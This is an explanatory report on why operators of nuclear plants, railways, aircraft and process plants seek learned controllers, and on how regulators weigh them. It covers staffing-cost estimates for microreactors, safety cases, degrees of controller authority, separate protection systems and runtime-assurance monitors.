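# Economic pressure for autonomy in safety-critical industries and how regulators respond

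## Learned controllers and the regulators who must approve them

In safety-critical industries such as nuclear power, railways, aviation and process plants (refineries and chemical works), an operating mistake can kill people or contaminate land. These industries pay many people to operate, watch and inspect machinery, although machines took over much of the routine control work decades ago. Learned controllers are newer, and their behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Cost drives much of the interest in them. Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues, all staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), report in *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities* that plant operators and reactor designers are looking at autonomous controls to lower operating and maintenance costs.

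That interest eventually leads a company to ask a regulator to let a trained model move a control rod (the neutron-absorbing rod that raises or lowers a reactor's power), a valve, a train or an aircraft. The regulator's answer depends first on what kind of controller the company proposes and what the controller would replace.

### Three ways to control a valve

Controllers work in feedback loops. A sensor takes a measurement, the controller compares it with a target and adjusts a piece of equipment, the plant responds, and the sensor measures again. For example, a controller might keep the level of a water tank at 2 metres while customers downstream draw from it. The controller opens the inlet valve further when the level drops and closes it a little when the level rises. This works without a forecast of how much water the customers will use.

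The standard device for this job is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds up three terms:

valve movement = Kp × error + Ki × (error accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of error)

The error is the target minus the measured level, and an engineer chooses the three K constants. If the level has fallen from its target of 2 metres to 1.8, the error is 0.2 metres. With Kp at 50 percentage points per metre, the proportional term opens the valve by 10 points. Suppose demand has risen so far that the valve must stay exactly 10 points further open just to keep up. With the proportional term alone, the level stops falling but never recovers, because those 10 points last only as long as the error does. The integral term corrects this by growing until the level is back at 2 metres. With Ki at 0.5 points per metre per second, an error of 0.2 metres that persists for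 a minute adds another 6 points. The derivative term responds to how fast the level is changing, and limits overshoot by easing the valve back when the level is climbing fast.

A reviewer can read a PID loop's three constants off a data sheet and, with a model of the tank, calculate how close the loop is to oscillating. A loop tuned at half production may swing wildly at full production, but the reviewer can find that by calculation before anyone opens the valve.

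A rule-based automatic system follows rules that engineers write as conditions and actions, such as "if the level passes 2.5 metres, shut the inlet", rather than tracking a target. Kim and colleagues describe much of the automation in operating reactors as working this way, closing a valve or tripping (shutting down) the reactor when a measurement reaches a fixed setpoint. Rules that force a safe state usually belong to a protection system, separate from the control system that runs the plant from moment to moment. A reviewer can list the rules and test each one, but a large plant has many, and their combinations can have unexpected effects.

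The learned controller takes the same place in the loop, receiving measurements and outputting a valve position. It is typically a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula whose coefficients come from training. A small network with ten sensor inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output has 4,929 coefficients, against three for the PID controller, and hardly any of them corresponds to something an engineer could name. But the network can use many measurements at once and handle effects that interact, while a basic PID loop follows a single measurement.

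Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such a controller. The network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a rule written by engineers scores the results, for instance with a point for every second the level stays near 2 metres and a heavy penalty for an overflow. An algorithm then adjusts the coefficients to make actions that led to higher total scores more likely. The process repeats over thousands or millions of attempts.

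The engineers choose the scoring rule and the simulator, but nobody writes down the controller's behaviour itself. This complicates certification, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) explained in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Developers conventionally derive a system's behaviour from written requirements, level by level, which may be hard to do with a trained model. The model's performance depends heavily on its training data and may be sensitive to changes in data quality or operating context.

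A frozen model, one that does not change in service, can be about as repeatable as a PID loop, so randomness is mostly not a concern. The same inputs give the same output. But an engineer cannot tell from 4,929 coefficients what the valve will do when the model receives inputs that nobody tried. This is why explainability, the degree to which a person can correctly learn why a system produced an output, becomes an issue.

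### Automation, remote operation and autonomous operation

Applications to regulators often use these terms interchangeably. Automation is the broadest. The NRC staff's *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Factory-Fabricated Micro-Reactors*, which accompanied a January 2024 paper to the agency's commissioners, defines "automated" as the independent performance of tasks by technology, without continuous input from an operator, a definition that would include a thermostat.

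The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule usually known as Part 57, defines remote operation as command and control of the plant from outside the site boundary. Only observing plant data from off site counts as remote monitoring. The distinction depends on the word "controls", which the agency defines as equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (how fast the chain reaction grows or dies away). This definition has legal force because the Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for anyone who operates the controls but leaves the agency to define them. As the NRC staff point out, existing rules therefore prevent an unlicensed grid dispatcher from directly changing a reactor's output, even though that arrangement might be convenient for a remote community with a small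 grid.

Autonomous operation is the least clear of these terms. The NRC's proposed Part 57 would define it as running the plant and keeping it safe, in both normal conditions and accidents, without human intervention, outside commands or "active control system input". Read literally, the last condition would exclude a reactor that stays safe only because a learned controller keeps adjusting it. A reactor whose fuel loses reactivity as it heats up, and which sheds its heat by natural circulation, could meet the definition without a computer.

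The NRC staff had similarly said in 2024 that a design can achieve autonomy through simplicity and passive safety features, without much automation. They cited a 1960 Oak Ridge study, which found that an unattended nuclear plant would need a fairly simple design because its safety systems had to be reliable enough to need no regular maintenance.

Kim and colleagues, at the same agency, define "autonomous" differently. For them, an automated system follows fixed setpoints or scripts, while an autonomous one weighs several inputs and trends and can act in situations it was not programmed for. They explicitly class passive safety systems as automated but not autonomous. The same simple reactor could therefore be autonomous under the proposed rule but not under the staff paper. The NRC would also let applicants substitute their own definitions of such terms if their safety analysis supports them,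 so a reviewer has to establish what the word means before judging anything else. A workable core meaning is operation without a human operator, including the handling of specified upsets, regardless of the technology used.

Most automation in service today has no learned part. Lille's metro has carried passengers without drivers since 1983. Its control equipment enforces safe distances and speeds that engineers worked out in advance, and platform doors keep people off the track, so the trains seldom meet anything their designers did not foresee. Airliner autopilots were landing passenger flights in 1965. They run control laws that engineers wrote, many of them closely related to the PID loop, with constants that change with speed and altitude on a preset schedule. Refineries come somewhat closer to learning with model predictive control, in which a computer plans valve movements using a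 model fitted to plant tests, but engineers still choose the model's structure and set its limits.

Small reactors may start out the same way. According to the NRC staff, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, expects early microreactors to follow grid demand automatically but probably without artificial intelligence. The staff described the use of AI to control safety-significant operations as unresolved. The long record of metros and autopilots is good evidence for hand-written rules in predictable surroundings, but it is very weak evidence about neural networks and does little to support an application to use one.

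### Fixed rules, demonstrated outcomes and the safety case

Prescriptive rules specify how an applicant must achieve a result. For existing US reactors, one NRC regulation sets the minimum number of licensed operators who must be on site, and an inspector can check compliance by counting them. Under performance-based rules, the applicant chooses how to achieve the required result and must demonstrate it. The NRC's rules for instrumentation and control are mostly performance-based. According to NRC staff, an applicant must show that the equipment is reliable (through measures such as testing and fail-safe design) and robust (through redundancy, independence and diversity), whatever technology it uses.

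A utility that installed an excellent learned controller would still need the same number of operators, because the staffing rule does not depend on the controller's performance. To cut any of those posts, the utility would need an exemption. The instrumentation rules do not generally exclude neural networks by name, but they list deterministic behaviour among the marks of robustness and put the burden of proof on the applicant.

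US nuclear regulation is becoming more outcome-based. In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published Part 53, an optional licensing route that Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes as less prescriptive than the older Parts 50 and 52. NRC staff had already written in a planning document, *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), that the draft of Part 53 would accommodate smaller crews, since one person might run several microreactors. Part 57 would go further. According to the NRC's summary, applicants could include design features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. Guidance for reviewers of such applications is lagging, and NRC staff scheduled their long-term guidance on remote and autonomous operation for summer 2027.

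Prescriptive rules are easy to check, but they lock in the technology of the time they were written. Performance-based rules allow better designs but require much more of the reviewer, who has to weigh evidence. How much more depends on the target. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys what safety-critical engineering demands, and one of its examples is the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. No test programme for a new design will demonstrate that rate directly, so the applicant has to argue from the design, analysis and partial testing.

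Engineers call such an argument, with its evidence attached, a safety case: a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One for the water tank might begin with the claim that the learned controller is no more likely to overflow the tank than the PID loop it replaces, at production rates between 40 and 100 per cent. That range is the operating domain, the declared conditions within which the applicant has shown that the controller works. Narrower claims support the main one:

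- A separate float switch shuts the inlet at 2.5 metres, whatever the controller does.
- The simulator matches the real tank to within 2 centimetres.
- The controller held the level through 10,000 simulated upsets.
- Staff will switch back to the PID loop if production leaves the declared range.

Each claim rests on a test record, a calculation or a procedure, and the reviewer looks for the weakest support, which here is probably the simulator. If its builders left out some kind of upset, neither the training nor the 10,000 tests included it. The safety argument depends mostly on the float switch, which would support the same argument for a bad controller.

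Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. But preparing a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod and the 14 people aboard over Afghanistan found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious hazards.

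### Who approves what

Whether anyone outside the company examines the argument before the controller goes into service varies by industry.

| Industry | Authority | What needs approval beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors | NRC | The plant's licence, the people who operate the controls, and plant changes above a threshold in the rules |
| Aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the US, EASA in the EU | The aircraft design, through a type certificate, and major changes to it |
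| US railways | Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) | Certain train-control systems, and waivers from its safety rules |
| US process plants | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and Environmental Protection Agency | Often nothing, for a change of controller |

State safety agencies, rather than the FRA, oversee most city metros, so an American freight railway that points to driverless metros is relying on another regulator's experience with a different technology.

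Process plants are unusual because the company itself assesses whether a new controller is safe. Where a US plant holds large enough quantities of hazardous chemicals, OSHA requires the company to follow a written management-of-change procedure before it alters the process or its equipment, unless it is replacing like with like. Swapping a PID loop for a neural network does not count as like for like, so the company has to assess the effect on safety. Government inspectors may see that assessment only later, perhaps after an accident. In a refinery, the reviewer is often an engineer who works for the same company as the manager who wants the savings.

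EASA suggests that authorities have applicants describe the system's intended function, limits, human role, data, validation evidence and monitoring before anyone discusses approval routes in detail. A reviewer in any of the four industries can work in a similar order, starting with what the change would save, because that shows where the pressure comes from and whose work is at stake. The reviewer can then settle how much authority the controller would have, meaning the actions it may take without a person's approval, and what evidence can stand in for an explanation of its behaviour. The last questions are which rules apply, whether people may leave, and under what conditions the controller must lose its authority again.

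## Working out what autonomy saves

A cost case for autonomy compares the same plant with and without the added automation. The yearly saving is the pay of the staff who leave, minus the yearly cost of the equipment that replaces them and any new costs, such as data links, remote staff and extra outages. The result depends heavily on the baseline, since almost any automation looks profitable compared with an overstaffed plant.

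### Four ways to staff a microreactor

Microreactors produce so little power that each salary adds a lot to the price of their electricity. Naranjo De Candido, Buongiorno and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Technoeconomic Opportunities in Automation for Nuclear Microreactors*, estimated the cost of four staffing arrangements for a site with a single reactor. They used a research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which has about 250 sensors and produces 6 megawatts of heat, as a stand-in for a microreactor.

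The estimate starts from an annual wage of $110,000. Overtime, benefits, bonuses and payroll tax raise the cost of one full-time employee to $178,500 a year. A post that someone must fill day and night takes the equivalent of five full-time employees, or about $890,000 a year.

| Arrangement | FTE per reactor | Staff, $ million a year | Added equipment and data, $ million a year | Total, $ million a year |
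|---|---|---|---|---|
| First units, with armed guards | 22 | 3.93 | none | 3.93 |
| Reference, without guards | 12 | 2.14 | none | 2.14 |
| Predictive maintenance, operators on site | 5 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Nobody permanently on site | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The first units have two guards and two operators on duty at all times, plus two daytime maintenance workers. The reference arrangement drops the guards, assuming a security analysis will show that outside police could respond in time. With predictive maintenance, sensors and software take over the rounds of equipment checks, and one operator per shift stays to adjust the reactor's power. In the last arrangement, the control system follows electricity demand by itself. Remote monitors watch the data and can send only a shutdown command. Licensed operators travel to the site to restart the reactor.

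A reviewer can reproduce most of this calculation by hand. On every eight-hour shift, staff read each of the 250 sensors twice, at 30 seconds per reading, and then spend a minute on one further check of each. That takes 8.3 hours, slightly more than one person can do, not counting any time spent adjusting the power. The model rounds up to two operators per shift. The authors chose both times by judgement, and a small change in either can add another operator per shift, which means five more salaries.

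The equipment needs one more step, because a purchase price and a salary are not comparable until the price becomes a yearly sum:

yearly cost = purchase price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the cost of capital and n is the equipment's life in years. At 8 per cent over ten years, each dollar of equipment costs 14.9 cents a year. Connecting the reactor's 250 sensors and 55 actuators (the devices that carry out commands) costs $5,000 each, or about $1.5 million in total, which is $227,000 a year. Data-link hardware costs $500,000, or $75,000 a year, and secure transmission adds a fee of $60,000 a year. Staff cost another $18,000, which brings the total to the $380,000 shown in the table. Equipment and data make up about 95 per cent of this remaining cost.

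Going from the reference arrangement to an empty site saves $1.76 million a year. About 62 per cent of that, $1.09 million, comes with predictive maintenance, when an operator is still on site around the clock. Removing that last post saves $0.87 million in staff costs and adds $0.20 million in equipment and fees, for a net saving of $0.67 million. Dropping the guards saves $1.79 million, slightly more than all the automation together, but whether that is acceptable depends on the security analysis and hardly at all on the controller.

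Transients, meaning departures from steady running such as a shutdown, a restart or a drifting reading, take up less than 1 per cent of staff time. Naranjo De Candido and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to automate them, since they are hard to automate and cost only about $20,000 a year to manage. The savings therefore come from cutting routine staffing. But an operator who spends nearly the whole year on rounds is also there when something rare goes wrong, and the cost model puts no value on that. It assumes that the separate protection system will shut the reactor down and keep it cool without human help. If that is wrong for some kind of transient, the company has saved money by giving up a safety function.

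### How far to trust the estimate

The model covers only operators, remote monitors, guards and the workers who check equipment. It leaves out repair crews, engineers, managers, trainers and purchasing staff, and any change in plant availability. MIT's reactor does not generate electricity, so there is no turbine to look after. Some of the simplifications make the saving look too small. For example, the model includes a single maintenance worker to handle all the systems on site, but a real plant might need six specialists, according to the paper.

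The figure for remote monitors is the weakest. The paper assumes 24 interventions a year at each reactor, lasting four hours each. That is 96 hours, or 0.05 of an FTE, from which it infers that one monitor could cover 20 reactors. It leaves the question of whether a person can watch 20 to later research. The arithmetic also has a problem, because one FTE works only about 1,790 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Twenty reactors at 0.05 FTE each therefore add up to one monitor who is at the desk a fifth of the time. Keeping someone there day and night takes five FTE, which at this rate requires 100 reactors.

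Fixing this costs little. With one monitor always on duty for every 20 reactors, the yearly cost per reactor rises from $0.38 million to about $0.42 million. With one for every five, it rises to about $0.55 million, still 74 per cent below the reference. A reviewer can therefore insist on far fewer reactors per person without undermining the business case.

The paper also varies its inputs one at a time. The saving, 82 per cent in the main case, fell to 69 per cent when an FTE cost $100,000 and rose to 89 per cent when it cost $300,000. Tripling the price of the control equipment cut the saving to 61 per cent, while changing the refuelling interval hardly affected it. But for a reactor with fewer than about 100 sensors, predictive maintenance alone cost more than it saved, because the same number of operators had to stay. A very simple reactor may therefore have no profitable intermediate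 step towards autonomy.

The US Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, paid for the work under a project on "staff minimization", and two of the four authors worked at its Idaho National Laboratory (INL). Another INL team had already studied a different way to save money. *Remote nuclear microreactors* (Bryan and colleagues, 2023) compared reactors that each have their own control room with a fleet run from one centre. The team assumed that the work of running N reactors grows as N^0.6, a rule of thumb engineers use to estimate how cost rises with plant size. On that assumption, a hundred reactors need about 16 times the resources of one, and the operating cost of monitoring and control falls by 88 per cent.

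When the team let the exponent vary between 0.6 and 1, the saving dropped to about 72 per cent. Against sites that already run three reactors from a shared control centre, it dropped from 76 to 44 per cent. At an exponent of 1, little of the saving remains except what comes from lower wages and cheaper housing in a city. Most of the result depends on a rule about the price of larger plants, which is weak evidence for how many reactors a person can watch.

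The industry's own staffing plan, in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulation of Rapid High-Volume Deployable Reactors in Remote Applications* (2024), suggests 80 to 150 FTE for a fleet of around 100 remotely run reactors, including the technicians who visit them. That is 0.8 to 1.5 FTE per reactor, at least eight times the figure of 0.10. For reactors with on-site staff, the plan suggests only 3 to 5 FTE per site, because a single operator could also do minor maintenance and security work.

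With this smaller crew, moving off site would save at most about $390,000 per reactor a year, and could lose about $90,000, if Naranjo De Candido and colleagues' full instrument and data costs applied. A simpler reactor would need fewer instruments, so the loss may never occur, but most of the $1.76 million depends on starting with twelve people. The institute had an incentive to describe small crews, because it was asking the NRC for lighter rules and lower fees.

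### What the saving does to the price of power

*Microreactor Economics* (Hanna, Al-Dawood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first unit of a liquid-metal-cooled microreactor would produce electricity at $330 per megawatt-hour, and later units at $160. Each would generate about 6 megawatts, or roughly 52,000 megawatt-hours a year. At that output, twelve on-site staff costing $1.76 million a year would add about $34 per megawatt-hour. The INL estimates already assume remote monitoring, so adding these staff would raise the later figure from $160 to about $194. Automation would then cut the price by about a sixth, though this comparison is rough because the staffing figures come from a different reactor.

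The same INL cost tool assumes one guard per shift, which costs about $950,000 a year, compared with about $120,000 for remote monitoring. Hanna and colleagues expect factory production to make reactor components much cheaper, but they list operating staff among the costs that fall little with experience. If components do get cheaper, staff will therefore make up a larger share of the price.

Estimates of the total price differ by as much as the saving. A year earlier, INL (2025) had put later units of a 20-megawatt liquid-metal design at $131, or $29 lower, though its assumptions may have differed. The highest estimate in *Evaluation of Nuclear Microreactor Cost-competitiveness in Current Electricity Markets* (2025) is about $78, with capital costs below $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with Hanna and colleagues' $12,000 for later units. A saving of $34 would be decisive at $78 but fairly minor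 for a first unit at $330.

The Nuclear Energy Institute expects staffing to be a small part of operating and maintenance costs, in which it counts fuel. The 30 to 50 staff of its ten-site fleet, at $178,500 each, would cost $5 million to $9 million a year, out of a total of $90 million to $120 million.

### Train crews and inspections

In 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the freight railroads' trade group, asked the US government to repeal the federal rule on crew size. It cited a 2016 estimate by the consultancy Oliver Wyman that one-person crews would save $264.7 million over the first ten years, assuming railroads adopted them gradually. That is about $26 million a year for the whole industry, while Union Pacific alone takes in about $24 billion a year. The annual saving would presumably be larger once railroads had fully made the change.

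In 2016, the FRA estimated that such a rule would cost between $6 million and $28 million. According to the AAR, the agency ignored the wages that railroads could save if allowed to run trains with one person. If so, the two estimates measure different things, and choosing a number between them would not resolve the disagreement.

Railroads can make some savings without smaller crews or machine learning. In 2021 the FRA estimated that a proposed rule on electronic brake records would save $15 million to $30 million a year. The rule would let cars with a valid record travel 2,500 miles between certain brake and mechanical tests, up from 1,500. The annual savings could therefore be about as large as those from one-person crews in the first decade after that change.

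The AAR puts no price on other items in its request. It says railroads run more than 180,000 needless electrical tests a year on signalling equipment that already monitors itself. If each test took half an hour at $100 an hour, they would cost about $9 million a year. The AAR also claims that automated track inspection, one of its top priorities, lowers costs, but it gives no dollar figure. A usable estimate of the savings would require the hours inspectors spend on each route, the hours they block the track, and the cost of checking the machine's false alarms.

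The AAR's members would keep most of these savings, while rail workers' unions have jobs to protect. The Brotherhood of Railroad Signalmen's *Labor Overview* (2025) counts 66 rules that the AAR is targeting and describes them as safety-critical.

### Pilots

In 2017 the investment bank UBS forecast that pilotless aircraft could save the aviation industry more than $35 billion a year, and suggested that the technology might be ready around 2025. UBS was writing for investors who wanted to know how large the market could become. In its own survey, 54 per cent of respondents said they were unlikely to board a pilotless plane. The savings have not been realised, because at the end of 2026 airlines still carry passengers with two pilots in the cockpit. Even a more modest proposal, to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise, stalled after EASA found in 2025 that nobody could yet show it to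 be as safe as having two.

An estimate for one aircraft is easier to check than an industry total. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of airline pilots at $226,600 in May 2024. If an airliner flies 3,500 hours a year and each pilot flies 700, filling the second seat takes five pilots, who cost about $1.1 million before benefits. With 150 passengers on two-hour flights, that is a little over $4 per passenger. Benefits would raise the figure, and the lower pay of first officers would reduce it. Removing the second pilot saves money only if any new cockpit equipment, data links and pilots on the ground cost less than this.

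### Process plants

Wages usually matter less in a refinery or chemical works, where one operator may already look after hundreds of control loops. A learned controller on a single distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling, is unlikely to reduce the number of operators. Its savings come from using less energy and making less product that fails its specification.

Suppose a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour for 8,000 hours a year. At $25 a tonne, the steam costs $2 million a year, so a 5 per cent cut saves $100,000. If the column makes 20 tonnes of product an hour, and off-specification product sells for $200 a tonne less, avoiding 100 hours of it a year saves $400,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a company can replace them with measured ones, because plants meter their steam and test their product.

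Savings from autonomy have to be measured against good conventional control. Yokogawa, which sells the technology, reported that a learned controller at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan cut steam use by about 40 per cent compared with manual control. A well-tuned conventional controller might have captured part of that gain.

A reviewer should also ask where the energy saving comes from. Operators often run a column hotter than necessary, or make its product purer, so that a disturbance does not push it out of specification. A controller that runs closer to the limit saves steam by using up that margin. If the limit concerns only product quality, the worst result is a spoiled batch, but if it concerns pressure or temperature, the company may be saving money by giving up some of its safety margin.

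### When there is nobody to hire

Some companies want automation because they cannot find staff at any wage. Bryan and colleagues point out that Alaska, a likely early market for microreactors, has no operating reactors and so no local supply of reactor operators. *Proposed operation levels for remotely operated nuclear reactors*, also from INL, describes the logistics and cost of stationing highly trained people at remote sites as a possible obstacle to building reactors there. In such cases automation saves more than an operator's salary, because a plant that cannot be staffed earns no revenue.

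But an employer can cause its own shortage of workers. When US rail freight service deteriorated in 2022, the chairman of the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates the railroads' business practices, noted that the largest railroads had cut their workforce by 29 per cent in six years. A company that claims a shortage should be able to show how long its posts stay vacant, what pay it offered and how many people it is training.

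Automation also creates demand for other scarce workers. The travelling operators who restart an unattended reactor need licences, and more instruments need more engineers. The American Nuclear Society article *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* describes operators of advanced reactors as taking few manual actions in routine running and mostly monitoring, diagnosing and dealing with exceptions. These operators will need simulator training to replace the daily practice at the controls that gave earlier operators their expertise, and the cost of that training should be subtracted from the savings.

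### Costs on the other side

Assurance, the work of producing evidence that a system is safe, is mostly a one-off cost, so the cost per unit falls as the fleet grows. If the evidence for an unattended reactor cost $50 million, spreading that over ten years at 8 per cent would come to about $7.5 million a year. Removing the last on-site operator saves $0.67 million a year per reactor, so the company would need 12 reactors to break even. It would also have to pay for the evidence before it saved on staff, because the first units still have full crews.

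Regulators can raise or lower the cost of autonomy. The FRA's 2024 crew-size rule, for instance, requires a risk assessment from railroads that want to start one-person operations in the most complex settings. The Nuclear Energy Institute calculated that its remote-fleet business model works if the NRC's annual fee is below about $20,000 to $30,000 per site. That range reflects what the industry would need and is little guide to what adequate oversight would cost.

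Remote operation brings communication and security costs that are easy to underestimate. Naranjo De Candido and colleagues call for isolating the protection system from every outside network and sending the remote shutdown command over a separate channel. They budget for link hardware and secure transmission, but not for a security team or the output lost to false alarms. They also suggest that a prolonged loss of contact with the monitoring centre might justify a shutdown. If a restart then took two weeks, a 6.2-megawatt reactor would lose about 2,100 megawatt-hours, worth roughly $330,000 at $160 per megawatt-hour. Two such shutdowns a year would cancel the saving from removing the last operator.

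The model also omits insurance. Insurers have no loss record for unattended commercial reactors and little loss data on learned controllers in any of these industries. A written quotation for the plant as proposed would be much better evidence than an applicant's assumption that premiums will stay the same.

### Signs of a weak cost case

A few faults are easy to spot without redoing the whole calculation.

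- The applicant counts fractions of people. A controller that saves three hours of an operator's shift saves no wages if the operator has to stay for the other five, or if a staffing rule requires the post anyway.
- The learned controller gets credit for what ordinary automation would achieve. The Nuclear Energy Institute's business model, for instance, works with pre-programmed control. The case for a learned controller should include only what it saves beyond the conventional alternative.
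- A general percentage stands in for data from the plant. Naranjo De Candido and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects, for the claim that advanced analytics cut maintenance costs by 25 per cent on average. An average of that kind cannot show what a particular plant will save.
- Costs and savings come from different stages. The application prices equipment as if the company had already built a hundred units, but the first few will cost more and keep their crews.
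- Only the full request has a price. An applicant who wants to run a plant with nobody on site should also say what it would save with one operator there who can overrule the controller. Without that figure, the reviewer cannot tell how much of the saving depends on the extra authority.

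## Deciding how much authority the controller gets

A company can choose among several levels of automation, from software that only suggests actions to a control room with no operators. Stopping short of full automation may cost it little. In the microreactor estimate by Naranjo De Candido and colleagues, most of the saving from automation came with at least one operator still on site.

### Four degrees of authority

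At the water tank, the choices look like this:

| Degree of authority | What the learned controller does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Displays a suggested valve position | Decides, and moves the valve |
| Action after approval | Prepares each move and waits | Approves or rejects it |
| Direct control within limits | Moves the valve between 20 and 80 per cent open, by at most 5 points a minute | Watches, and can switch the controller off |
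| Unattended operation | Moves the valve and handles specified upsets | Is not on site, but may be able to send a shutdown command |

A controller that only gives advice is the easiest to approve, because a bad suggestion has no effect until someone follows it. The company can compare the suggestions with its operators' own decisions for months at little risk. This arrangement saves little money, though, because the company still employs the operators.

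A system's good record as an adviser is also limited evidence that it will perform well as a controller. In *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture*, El-Genk and Schriener (2026) trained neural networks to position the control rods of a simulated microreactor. The first networks learned from examples of correct rod positions and predicted them very accurately, but performed poorly when they had to control the simulated reactor. The likely reason is that a controller's errors change the next measurements it receives, which doesn't happen when its outputs are only displayed. The team then switched to reinforcement learning, with the networks connected to the simulated reactor during training. The new networks kept the rods within 0.7 per cent of their target positions during start-up.

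If the controller can act only after approval, a person checks every move, which suits decisions that come slowly. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau et al., 2026) describes such an arrangement at PUR-1, Purdue University's small research reactor. A screen shows the operator recommended actions and their forecast consequences, and the operator can apply one to a test rig in the reactor pool. But the software updates every second, and a person couldn't usefully approve moves that often.

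Direct control makes sense where speed matters or several valves have to move together. It may also cope better with poor measurements. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, 2025), the learned controllers had lower errors and moved the equipment less than a PID controller when noise was added to the power readings of a simulated microreactor.

The protection these limits give depends on how engineers enforce them. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads a related project at PUR-1, enforces them in two ways. Fixed rules first narrow the set of actions the software may consider. A neural network then forecasts the result of each remaining action. The software discards any action forecast to breach a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. The fixed rules hold even if the network performs badly, but the second check fails if the forecast is wrong.

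Unattended operation removes the last on-site salary, and it may be the only option where nobody can be hired. A remotely supervised plant must sometimes run unattended too. El-Genk and Schriener point out that a remote reactor must be able to run safely by itself when its communication link fails. A reviewer should therefore assess such a plant's controller as unattended for the longest outage that could occur.

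What a controller can do depends on its output as well as its degree of authority. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese supplier of control systems, distinguishes AI that suggests target values to operators, AI that enters target values into existing control loops, and AI that sets the valves directly. Entering targets still gives the AI substantial control, because a PID loop follows whatever target it receives. If the learned controller enters a target of 2.4 metres, the loop will fill the tank to that level.

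### Why protection stays separate

A protection system, unlike a control system, usually does nothing until a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License* for PUR-1 describes a typical arrangement. If power is rising by 6 per cent a second, the equipment stops operators from withdrawing the rods. At 8 per cent it starts to lower the power, and at 15 per cent it shuts the reactor down. It also shuts the reactor down if power reaches 12 kilowatts, and the safety rods must be fully inserted within one second. Technicians can test each threshold by feeding in a simulated signal.

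Engineers keep the control and protection systems separate mainly because one of the protection system's jobs is to respond when the control system fails. Suppose the control system fails dangerously once in ten years, and the protection system fails to respond one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail at once about every 10,000 years. But if one control failure in 20 also disables the protection system, perhaps because they share a computer, both fail at once about every 200 years.

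US reactor rules require this separation. In process plants, the international standard IEC 61511 normally lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system. The safety case therefore rests mostly on other equipment, and that part of the case stays largely the same when a neural network replaces a PID loop.

Companies have little reason to propose a learned model for the protection system. Comparing a measurement with a threshold is already fast and cheap, and a learned model would not save any steam. Real accidents are so rare that developers would have to train the model almost entirely on simulated ones. The reviewer would also lose a rule that anyone can read and test.

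A learned controller kept out of the protection system can still reduce safety by making the plant rely on that system more often. Suppose the new controller pushes the plant to a shutdown threshold once a month, while the old one did so once in ten years. If the protection system fails one time in 1,000, it would fail when needed about once in 83 years instead of once in 10,000 years. An application should include an estimate of how often the new controller will trigger the protection system, and the trial data should include the actual count.

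Shutdown also halts a refinery's production, and it isn't an option for an aircraft in flight. Runtime assurance adds a layer that takes over earlier than a shutdown system would and keeps the plant or aircraft running.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

In runtime assurance, an unverified controller runs the equipment as long as a simple, verified one could still take over in time. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) trace its later use in flight control and spacecraft. Their company, MSBAI, builds software on the same pattern, so they have an interest in its success.

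For the water tank, it could work as follows:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and outputs a valve position.
2. Every five seconds a monitor, which is a program short enough for engineers to check completely, compares the water level with a fixed switching level.
3. Below the switching level, the learned controller's output goes to the valve. At or above it, the monitor disconnects the learned controller.
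4. A verified fallback shuts the inlet and keeps it shut until the level is down to 2.1 metres. The PID loop then takes over, and an operator decides when to reconnect the learned controller.

Leaving the reconnection to an operator stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly when the level hovers around the switching point.

The switching level has to leave enough room for the fallback to work:

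switching level = limit − v × t − ½ × v × T − e

Here v is the fastest the water can rise, t is the time between checks, T is the time the valve takes to close, and e is the largest sensor error. The ½ is needed because the inflow falls steadily to zero as the valve closes. Suppose the water can rise by 1 centimetre a second, the monitor checks every 5 seconds, the valve closes in 20 seconds and the sensor may be wrong by 2 centimetres. The margin is then 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 centimetres. To keep the water below the float switch at 2.5 metres, the monitor must disconnect the learned controller at 2.33 metres.

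This calculation depends on the engineers knowing the plant accurately. If someone installs a larger pump and the water can rise by 3 centimetres a second, the margin must grow to 47 centimetres. A monitor still set to 2.33 metres would act too late. Setting it correctly, to 2.03 metres, would disconnect the learned controller whenever the level was 3 centimetres above target, which would remove most of the controller's benefit.

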